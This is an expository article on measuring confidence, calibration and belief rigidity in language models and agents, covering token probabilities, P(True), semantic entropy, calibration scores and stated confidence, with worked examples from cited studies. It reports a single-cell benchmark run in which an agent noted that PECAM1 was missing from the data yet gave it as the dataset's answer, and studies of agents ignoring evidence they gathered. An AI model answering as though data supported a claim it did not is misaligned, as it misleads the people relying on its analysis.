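# Measuring certainty and rigidity in language-model agents with token probabilities and stated confidence

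## What certainty, calibration and rigidity mean and how they are scored

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before writing each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can estimate how sure the model is from these probabilities, or they can ask it to state its confidence after its answer, for example as "90%" or "fairly sure". They use both measures to decide which answers need checking and, more recently, to find out whether a model revises an answer when the evidence justifies it.

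A token confidence is any score computed from token probabilities. A stated confidence, often called "verbalized confidence" in the literature, is a probability or phrase that the model writes about its own answer. Two other common signals are P(True), the probability the model gives to the token "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, and sampling agreement, the share of repeated samples that give the same answer.

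Token probabilities usually come as log probabilities. A token's log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, based on the text before it. A token with probability 0.9 has a log probability of about −0.11, one with 0.5 about −0.69 and one with 0.01 about −4.6, so values closer to zero mean the model was more certain. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the text grows. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36, even though the model had little doubt about any of them.

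Many models write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it acts through tools and reads the results. Its trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) represent a trajectory as a starting state followed by alternating actions and observations.

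Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave an agent a dataset of gene activity in single cells and asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. They had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the files. The agent's actions were pieces of code, and its observations were what the code returned. The agent wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list", then answered PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer correct. A confidence score could apply to a single token, one step or the whole run, and good calibration at one level does not guarantee it at another.

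### Wording and claim

Log probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, so the probability of any one wording can understate a model's certainty in the claim itself. Suppose a model asked to name the capital of France gives probability 0.40 to "Paris", 0.35 to "It's Paris", 0.20 to "The capital of France is Paris" and 0.05 to "Lyon". No wording reaches 0.5, but the three that name Paris total 0.95. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, gave this problem as their reason for looking beyond log probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the paraphrases works for a short answer, but a complicated claim has far too many paraphrases to list.

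Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, instead sample several answers and put two in the same cluster if each entails the other. They then compute the entropy over the clusters, which measures how widely probability is spread among them. In the Paris example, the entropy is 1.21 over wordings and 0.20 over meanings.

Whether two answers mean the same thing depends on the question. Asked for the launch date of a television service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the clustering treated these as disagreement. This is harder to judge for agents, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. Clustering also can't reveal a common misconception that the model has learned, because the model will repeat it in every sample. Agreement in meaning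 therefore shows that the model is certain, but testing whether that certainty is justified requires comparing confidence with outcomes.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is a separate property: how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Three scores are the most common in the literature. Let $c_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

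Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

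AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing.

For example, a model might answer twenty questions, ten at 0.9 confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 0.6, of which five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the answers, so ECE is 0.20. The squared errors sum to 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.3 for the answers at 0.9 and 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36 = 2.6 for those at 0.6, so the Brier score is 5.9/20 = 0.295. AUROC compares each of the eleven right answers with each of the nine wrong ones. The right answer has higher confidence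 in 30 of the 99 pairs, equal confidence in 49 and lower confidence in 20. Ties count as half, so AUROC is 54.5/99, or about 0.55.

Replacing every confidence with 0.55, the model's overall accuracy, reduces ECE to zero and improves the Brier score to 0.2475, but confidence no longer distinguishes between answers. A less drastic correction keeps the two groups and changes their confidences to their true accuracies, 0.6 and 0.5.

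| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.20 | 0.295 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 (relabelled) | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 for both (constant) | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |

Relabelling doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC stays the same. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, but unequally. An identity that Murphy published in 1973, which Lin and colleagues recount in their survey of agents, splits the score into a penalty for miscalibration, a reduction for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term fixed by overall accuracy. For the original model these are 0.05, 0.0025 and 0.2475. The model scores worse than the constant because it is miscalibrated, and its small ability to rank offsets little of that penalty. No single score is enough, because ECE and the Brier score are both better for the constant, even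 though it cannot rank answers, and AUROC would still be 0.55 if the model halved all its confidences.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) also uses the constant predictor to show that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the confidence score. On the nine wrong answers alone, the constant 0.55 has an ECE of 0.55. A model can be similarly miscalibrated on any topic where it is less accurate than its average, and a benchmark-wide ECE will not reveal it. Matta and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another. They measured sampling agreement in a Qwen reasoning model on two-step questions, and then on the second step alone with the first answer supplied. The second step alone cannot be harder than the full question, yet confidence in it was lower 31% of the time, an inconsistency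 that none of the three scores would detect.

### Bins, small samples and length

ECE depends on where the bins fall. Suppose nine of the ten answers at 0.6 had been right, and still only six of the ten at 0.9. If each group has its own bin, both gaps are 0.3, so ECE is 0.3. If one bin covers both groups, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75 and ECE is zero, because the underconfidence at 0.6 cancels the overconfidence at 0.9.

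Real stated confidences make this worse because they cluster on a few round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports on a 0–100 scale. For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, the same answers and confidences on one set of exam questions gave an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. A difference of two or three hundredths between papers that bin differently therefore means very little.

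Small samples push ECE upward because it uses absolute values, which stop chance gaps from cancelling. If a model states 0.9 confidence and has exactly a 90% chance of being right, its confidence and accuracy will still differ by about 0.07 on average in samples of ten answers. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions and fifteen equal-width bins each time, and the usual ECE estimate was substantially above zero throughout. The bias was worst for the perfectly calibrated model. Using bins with equal numbers of predictions reduced the bias. Studies of agents are prone to this problem because long runs are expensive, so samples tend to be small.

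AUROC needs no bins, but answer length can distort it. Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and many token-based confidence scores fall as text gets longer, so a score may rank answers well only because it tracks their length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on three reasoning models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. Token count alone, used as a measure of doubt, reached an AUROC of 0.686, slightly above semantic entropy (0.678) and the average entropy of the token probabilities (0.673). *U-Space* then sorted outputs into ten groups of similar length and computed AUROC within each. The AUROC of token count fell to 0.524, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A method that compares five passes through the model fell from 0.696 to about 0.60, while average token entropy lost only 0.015.

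The same comparison weakens the case for measuring entropy over meanings. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over wordings, on models such as LLaMA 2 that are now long out of date. On the 2026 reasoning models, with length controlled, semantic entropy beat average token entropy by 0.1 percentage points. The two studies used different token-level measures and tasks, so the second is not a replication of the first, but the advantage of semantic entropy clearly varies.

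Answer length can also bias the evaluation through grading. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven automatic ways of deciding whether an answer is right. Some count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and these tend to mark long answers wrong. If a confidence score also penalizes long answers, it agrees with the grader's mistakes, which inflates its AUROC. Random grading errors only pull AUROC toward 0.5. Length alone, used as a confidence score, looked competitive under word-overlap grading but came last when another language model graded the answers. Grading by a language model also agreed best with human judges.

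Whether length is a nuisance or a legitimate signal depends on what the score is for. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.965 for length on a set of competition mathematics problems, so length is a good choice for anyone who only wants to catch errors on such problems. But in all eight models tested, its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220 on a benchmark it had not been fitted to. A claim that token probabilities themselves carry information about correctness needs to be supported by an AUROC measured at matched length.

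### Rigidity

All these scores assess confidence at a single moment, whereas rigidity depends on how confidence changes. Rigidity means revising a belief less than the evidence warrants, or not at all. "Belief" here means only the probability that a model's output expresses, and the term implies nothing about an inner life.

To say how much revision the evidence warrants, one needs a standard, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. In the experiments of Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a model chooses between two answers and then learns that an adviser of known accuracy chose the other one. If the model's confidence was $p$ and the adviser is right with probability $r$, the confidence should become

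$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)\,r}$$

If $p$ = 0.8 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model should keep its answer but lower its confidence to 0.63. At $p$ = 0.99, the same advice should lower confidence only to 0.98, so a model that barely changes its confidence is responding correctly. At $p$ = 0.55, if the adviser who disagrees is right 90% of the time, confidence should fall to 0.12. A model that stayed at 0.55 would be rigid even though it was uncertain to begin with.

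An agent can therefore be highly certain of a belief without being rigid about it. A well-founded belief should be both certain and open to revision. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) gives the example of believing that a friend still lives in Germany. A person may hold this belief with near-complete confidence but drop it as soon as someone credible reports that the friend has moved. The paper contrasts such everyday beliefs with core beliefs, which shape how new information is interpreted and resist change even when a person acknowledges the evidence against them. A single confidence score cannot distinguish the two kinds, so a second measurement is needed after the evidence has arrived.

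Resistance to contrary advice is the form of rigidity that can be measured most directly, because the formula above gives the correct response in each case. Kumaran and colleagues found this resistance in models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3, which kept an answer more often when they were shown that they had given it. The same models also overreacted to advice that contradicted them. A model can therefore change its answer too rarely in one condition and too often in another, and an average over both may hide this.

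A subtler form of rigidity is updating in a way that is predictable from the prior belief. A forecaster at 70% who expects to be at 80% after an hour's reading ought to be at 80% already. The expected change in a rational reasoner's belief is therefore zero whatever the starting point, even if the size of the change is foreseeable. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Testing for it takes many questions, because any one belief may have grown stronger because the evidence favoured it. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of research papers, and found that beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The paper calls this belief entrenchment and uses its Martingale Score to measure it.

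*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used the same kind of test and found the opposite tendency, with models overreacting to new data. Between the two measurements of belief, He and colleagues had the model reason at length or debate a copy of itself, whereas the biochemical task gave it new results. A model may well respond differently to its own arguments than to data.

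The remaining form of rigidity applies especially to agents, which can gather evidence and then not use it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) calls this "belief inertia" in embodied agents, which keep to a prior belief despite explicit observations. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for it in more than 25,000 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all since replaced by newer models. A language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, an update and so on. In 68% of runs, the agent obtained a result and went on without incorporating it. That figure probably overstates rigidity, because the rate was highest (82%) in routine workflows, where a tool's output often gives no reason to change any belief. The 60% rate in tasks that required testing hypotheses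 is a better indicator of rigidity.

Zhang and Li avoid the problem by editing the data so that the right response is known in advance. They ran agents on each question with the evidence intact, removed or reversed. Agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the single-cell questions correctly, and 83% without any data. An agent answered correctly, reacted when the evidence was removed and also followed it when it was reversed only 41% of the time. The PECAM1 run belongs to this experiment. The agent's belief about biology was correct, and nothing in the edited files contradicted it, but its mistake was to answer a question about a dataset as though the dataset had supplied the answer. When Zhang and Li hid the gene names in ten such tasks, so that the agents could no longer rely on what they had learned about particular genes, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from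 58% to 93%.

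## Reading confidence from token probabilities

A language model computes its token probabilities in two stages. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the token's probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes nothing, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

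### Scoring a whole answer

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia as "Canberra" in two tokens, "Can" and "berra". To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three tokens have a non-negligible probability at each position.

| Position | Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Can" | 4 | 0.705 |
| 1 | "Sydney" | 3 | 0.259 |
| 1 | "Mel" | 1 | 0.035 |
| 2 | "berra" | 6 | 0.991 |
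| 2 | "ada" | 1 | 0.007 |
| 2 | "ning" | 0 | 0.002 |

Nearly all the uncertainty is at the first token, mostly between Canberra and Sydney. Once the model has written "Can", "berra" is almost certain to follow. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) gives three formulas for turning token probabilities into one score: the product, its length-normalized version and an entropy score. A fourth option is to take the lowest token probability in the answer.

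| Score | Formula | "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | $\prod_j p_j$ | 0.70 |
| Length-normalized probability | $\left(\prod_j p_j\right)^{1/L}$ | 0.84 |
| Minimum token | $\min_j p_j$ | 0.71 |
| Entropy score | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_j \left(1 - H_j/\ln K\right)$ | 0.65 |

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $H_j = -\sum_k p_{j,k}\ln p_{j,k}$ is the entropy over the $K$ most likely tokens at position $j$, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Entropy is highest, at $\ln K$, when all $K$ tokens are equally likely, so dividing by $\ln K$ keeps the score between 0 and 1.

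The scores diverge as the answer gets longer. If the model adds ten tokens about where Canberra lies, each with probability 0.99, the product falls to 0.63 and the length-normalized probability rises to 0.96, although the doubt about Sydney is the same. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that length normalization amounts to assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. That is sometimes roughly true, but when the right answer is a short name, a long answer may be a real sign of doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use the normalization anyway and concede that it has little theoretical justification. The minimum stays at 0.71, but an even choice between "the" and "a" can set the minimum for a whole paragraph. None of the four formulas identifies which token the claim depends on. Researchers also use such scores to choose among reasoning chains. For an agent,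 they also need a rule for combining the scores of its steps.

A token probability is the chance that the model writes a token, which can differ from the chance that an event happens. Toney and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as rolling a six-sided die. Every answer was a valid outcome, but the token probabilities consistently diverged from the true odds. If a model writes "4" with probability 0.9, that number is not its estimate of how often a die shows four. A token probability can naturally be read as confidence only when there is one right answer.

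### Multiple choice and P(True)

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of length, because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several large collections of such questions. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and the researchers read the probability of each letter. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

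When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last answer option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. A model can therefore compare the listed options without being able to judge each one on its own.

P(True) asks for that separate judgement, in a second prompt that offers a choice between "True" and "False". Some probability always leaks to other tokens, so Matta and colleagues normalize the score over the two that count:

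$$\hat{c} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

If a model assigns 0.54 to "True", 0.06 to "False" and 0.40 to other tokens, the normalized score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 give the same score, even though the model was about to write something else, so the denominator is worth checking in case it is tiny. Lin, Hilton and Evans compared stated confidence with both kinds of score, the "answer logit" for the answer's own probability and the "indirect logit" for the probability of a "True" token after the answer.

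Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that, without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. They suggest that a model has trouble judging its own samples because they lie near its boundary between right and wrong. In support, they found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when smaller models had written them. Adding twenty worked examples to the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but improved AUROC less. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, particularly on short-answer tasks.

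Results on newer models are less encouraging. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 hard factual questions to a Qwen reasoning model, without worked examples, and P(True) reached an AUROC of only 0.596. Its scores clustered near certainty whether or not the answer was right, whereas the 2022 models' scores clustered near 0.5. Matta and colleagues also added up P(True) over the different answers the model had given to each question. At most one of these answers can be right, so the total should be about 1, but it was off by 4.1 on average. The total can't fall below zero, so an average error that large means the model was giving high probabilities to several incompatible answers. P(True) may still be useful for sorting answers, but on this evidence its values can't be treated as probabilities.

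### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Free-form answers bring back the problem of wording, which grows quickly with length. A sentence with five places where either of two words would do equally well has 32 equivalent versions, so their average probability is at most about 0.03, even if the model is certain of the claim. What matters is the total for a meaning $c$, given a question $x$:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

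where the sum runs over every text $s$ that expresses $c$. Researchers estimate this total by sampling.

The simplest estimate is sampling agreement, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and takes the share in the largest group. Semantic entropy uses the same groups but also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If six of ten samples agree, agreement is 0.6 regardless of the other four. Semantic entropy is 0.67 if those four give the same rival answer and 1.23 if they give four different ones.

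Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, using a smaller model to group answers that implied each other in the context of the question. They summed the sequence probabilities within each group, then computed the entropy over the groups. In a hand check of 300 generations, the grouping was right for 92.7% on one question set and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues later added a "discrete" version, which uses each group's share of the samples instead of sequence probabilities and performed about as well. It needs no token probabilities, so they could apply it to GPT-4, for which OpenAI did not release them at the time.

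Both methods catch errors that vary from sample to sample. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answered KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Both answers read fluently, and only the variation revealed the error. In the 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) averaged an AUROC of 0.698, below semantic entropy's 0.790, even though P(True) was given worked examples. In 2026, Matta and colleagues found a larger gap, with agreement over 16 samples reaching 0.825 and P(True) 0.596 when both were tested on the same questions.

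This method takes extra computation. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question, which meant generating roughly ten extra answers. Comparing every pair in both directions would take up to 90 checks. These checks take little computation next to the sampling, since a small model can do them and each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each group. Long texts take more. To test biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each one into separate claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

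Small samples also limit what agreement can detect. An answer that the model gives 5% of the time will be missing from ten samples 60% of the time, so ten matching answers don't show that the model would always give that answer. Agreement also depends on the sampling settings and the wording of the question. A model that always writes its most likely token will agree with itself perfectly, and Matta and colleagues found that rephrasing a question changed agreement by 0.16 on average. An agreement of 0.8 may therefore mean different things in different papers.

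### How later training damages calibration

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) shows GPT-4's calibration before and after it was trained to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. It plots the probability of each option, A to D, against how often that option was right, on part of a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The pretrained model, which had only learned to predict text, was highly calibrated, and the later training made its calibration significantly worse. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and four-option questions are the easiest case for token probabilities.

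Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found the same pattern in free-form answers. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed in meaning. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered without a chain of thought. Many of the models trained further after pretraining were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

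Model size made little difference. Among the pretrained models, even those with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, however, had seen clear gains from size on multiple-choice questions. The two groups measured different things, so both results may hold. Small models may have had trouble with the lettered answer format.

Nakkiran and colleagues also propose an explanation for why pretraining produces calibration without explicitly training for it. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could predict the training text better by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it should already have made such an easy improvement. The researchers proved that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no improvements of this kind remain.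 Their claim that pretraining finds these improvements is partly conjecture, and it depends on the model being able to anticipate, before its first token, how its answers will be distributed.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested that condition by training small add-ons to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated where the add-on predicted well, which supports the theory. The condition should fail when a model has to work out the answer as it writes, and the pretrained models were miscalibrated on mathematics when they used a chain of thought. They were underconfident because, on grade-school problems, the most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the samples.

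Reward-based training removes the incentive to be calibrated. Suppose the evidence justifies 60% confidence in answer A and 40% in B. A model trained to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 0.6. If training gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, a model that answers A 60% of the time averages 0.52 points, while a model that always answers A averages 0.60. This pushes the probability of A towards 1, however weak the evidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses no points by guessing.

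If this explanation is right, further training that still uses a prediction loss should harm calibration less. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The version fine-tuned on example responses was better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. This result fits the theory, but it is a single comparison on a 2023 model.

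The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of the training. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, such models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by a user. A P(True) score can therefore depend on whether the proposed answer appears in the model's turn or the user's.

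### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the usual repair for overconfident token probabilities. It divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them less equal. Developers use the same operation to make generated text more or less varied. For calibration, a researcher chooses the $T$ that fits best on questions with known answers and applies it only to the reported confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that an Anthropic model trained with human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that $T = 2.5$ largely corrected the problem on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

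With two options, $T = 2.5$ lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86, 0.95 to 0.76 and 0.60 to 0.54. Questions ranked by confidence stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. With more than two options, the order can shift slightly because scaling flattens the probabilities more when there are many options, but the most probable option on each question stays the same. Temperature scaling can correct a model that is overconfident by a similar factor everywhere, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong.

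A single temperature also cannot move a two-way confidence across 0.5, which is a problem when a model is confident but usually wrong. Platt scaling can, because it multiplies the logit by one constant and adds another. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared the two methods on the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model since replaced, in rating how much emotional control a text expresses. ECE was 0.624 before correction, 0.351 after temperature scaling and 0.005 after Platt scaling.

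The Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.251, almost exactly what a constant confidence of 0.5 would give. Platt scaling brought it to 0.130, about what a constant confidence of 0.15 would give if 15% of the answers were right. These scores suggest that Platt scaling brought the confidences close to the model's true accuracy on the task, but that they still did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

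### Access to log probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read every logit, but users of a hosted model get only what the provider returns. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the current reference for one of its APIs, describes an option that returns the log probability of each token in the model's message and up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. That is enough to compute all four answer scores, but it may not be enough for P(True). If "False" is not among the 20, we know only that its probability is smaller than that of the last token listed.

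OpenAI warns that support for log probabilities differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure service, listed them as unsupported for reasoning models when o3 and o4-mini were current. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI allowed them only with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, neither that model nor GPT-6.1 Sol supports a reasoning effort of "none". If the earlier rule still applies, neither returns log probabilities. Older models without reasoning are less restricted. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer on OpenAI's forum showed a working request to GPT-4.1 nano for the full 20 alternatives.

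Research on token confidence therefore relies on older or open-weight models. Bouchard and Chauhan, for example, collected the top five log probabilities from GPT-4o mini and from four open-weight models hosted by Together AI. Sampling agreement needs only the text of the answers, so it still works with closed models. It has become less convenient, though, because OpenAI's newer models reject the parameter for requesting several answers in one call, so each sample now needs its own call.

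## Training a model to state its confidence

A model writes its stated confidence as ordinary text, so measuring it requires neither log probabilities nor repeated samples, but getting the model to state it accurately is difficult. Models learn from text in which people express confidence in their own abilities, which differ from the models' abilities. GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model from 2020, did better than most people on a computer security quiz but much worse on sums like 2 × 3 × 7. Lin, Hilton and Evans used this example to argue that a model needs training before it can describe its own uncertainty. Their 2022 experiment on GPT-3 was, to their knowledge, the first to produce calibrated confidence in natural language. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but researchers are still working on problems found in the experiment.

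### Three kinds of probability

Lin and colleagues compared three ways of getting a probability that GPT-3's answer is right. The table uses their example, "What is 952 − 55?", to which GPT-3 answers 897.

| Kind of probability | Where it comes from | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized probability | "61%" or "medium", written after the answer | GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type |
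| Answer logit | The normalized log probability of "897" | None |
| Indirect logit | The log probability of "True" after the answer | Whether that particular answer was right |

"Verbalized probability" is their name for stated confidence, and the indirect logit is P(True) with training added.

The answer logit can understate a model's confidence when a question has several right answers. For example, if a model asked to name a prime number below 208 spread its probability evenly over all 46, each would get about 0.02, although any of them would be right. The other two methods avoid this problem because they estimate the probability that the chosen answer is correct. A system can also state its confidence when the probabilities of its outputs can't be computed, such as when it looks things up in an outside source.

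### The CalibratedMath tasks and their labels

For their tests, Lin and colleagues wrote CalibratedMath, a set of 21 arithmetic tasks. Each task has sub-tasks that differ in the number of digits and in format, such as "1000" or "1,000".

| Group | Tasks | Sub-tasks | Example | Use in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-subtract | 7 | 109 | What is 10 more than 23,298? | Training |
| Multiply-divide | 8 | 71 | What is 515 mod 8? | Test |
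| Multi-answer | 6 | 16 | Name any prime number smaller than 100? | Test |

Arithmetic was suitable because some sub-tasks were predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. The pattern of difficulty differed from a person's, so GPT-3 could not do well by copying how people express doubt. Smaller models were unsuitable because they got so few questions right that stating 0% every time would have been reasonably calibrated.

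To give each training item a confidence label, the researchers drew 100 questions from each Add-subtract sub-task, recorded GPT-3's answers and labelled all 100 with the share it got right. The full training set had about 10,000 items. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the label after the question and answer. In a second version, it wrote one of five words instead, each covering a range of 20 percentage points. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest", so GPT-3 was evidently not relying on the ordinary meaning of confidence words.

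A label of this kind describes the group, so it is wrong for an easy item in a hard group. Lin and colleagues give the example of 10 × 10 = 100, which could get a low label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. Their data includes similar cases, such as an item labeled 19% on which GPT-3 correctly rounded 57,368 to 57,400.

Training for too long on such labels can also make confidence worse. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions right, both carry the label 50%. A model that stated 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have no squared error, yet training would push it towards 50% on both, where the squared error is 0.25. As training went on, the researchers saw GPT-3 keep getting closer to the labels while its squared error against the actual outcomes levelled off or rose, so they stopped after about 2,700 examples.

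### Results on new kinds of question

GPT-3's original answers stayed fixed, so the experiment tested only its confidence in them. Lin and colleagues report the mean squared error, which is the Brier score, and a calibration error that works like ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers. Both are shown here as percentages, and lower is better. The constant baseline always states the single confidence value that scored best on the training set.

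| Method | Squared error: multi-answer | Squared error: multiply-divide | Calibration error: multi-answer | Calibration error: multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, numbers | 22.0 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Stated confidence, words | 29.0 | 12.7 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Answer logit | 37.4 | 10.4 | 33.7 | 9.4 |
| Indirect logit | 33.7 | 11.7 | 38.4 | 7.1 |
| Constant baseline | 34.1 | 15.3 | 31.1 | 8.5 |

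On the multi-answer questions, confidence stated as a number had by far the lowest squared error. These questions were much easier for GPT-3 than the training tasks, with a median accuracy of 65% against 21%, so the model had to raise its confidence to be well calibrated. Its stated confidence rose, but not enough, and the confidence from both logit methods stayed far too low.

The ranking reversed on multiplication and division, where confidence stated as a number did worse than both logit methods and had the largest calibration error of all. The answer logit, which had no training, had the lowest squared error. Each of these questions has only one right answer, so the answer logit no longer splits its probability among several. These results support stated confidence most strongly for questions with many acceptable answers.

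A stricter baseline is a constant set to each test's own accuracy, about 58% and 18%. It would have scored 24.4 and 14.6, which we can calculate by removing the original constant's penalty for miscalibration, the square of its calibration error. Stated confidence in numbers was 2.4 points better than this baseline on the first test and 0.9 points worse on the second. Nobody could have known those accuracies in advance, so raising confidence on the easier questions was a real achievement, but the margin over the stricter baseline is small.

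Squared error was 7.0 points higher for confidence stated in words than in numbers on one test, and 2.8 points lower on the other. These differences fit poorly with Lin and colleagues' conclusion that words and numbers perform similarly.

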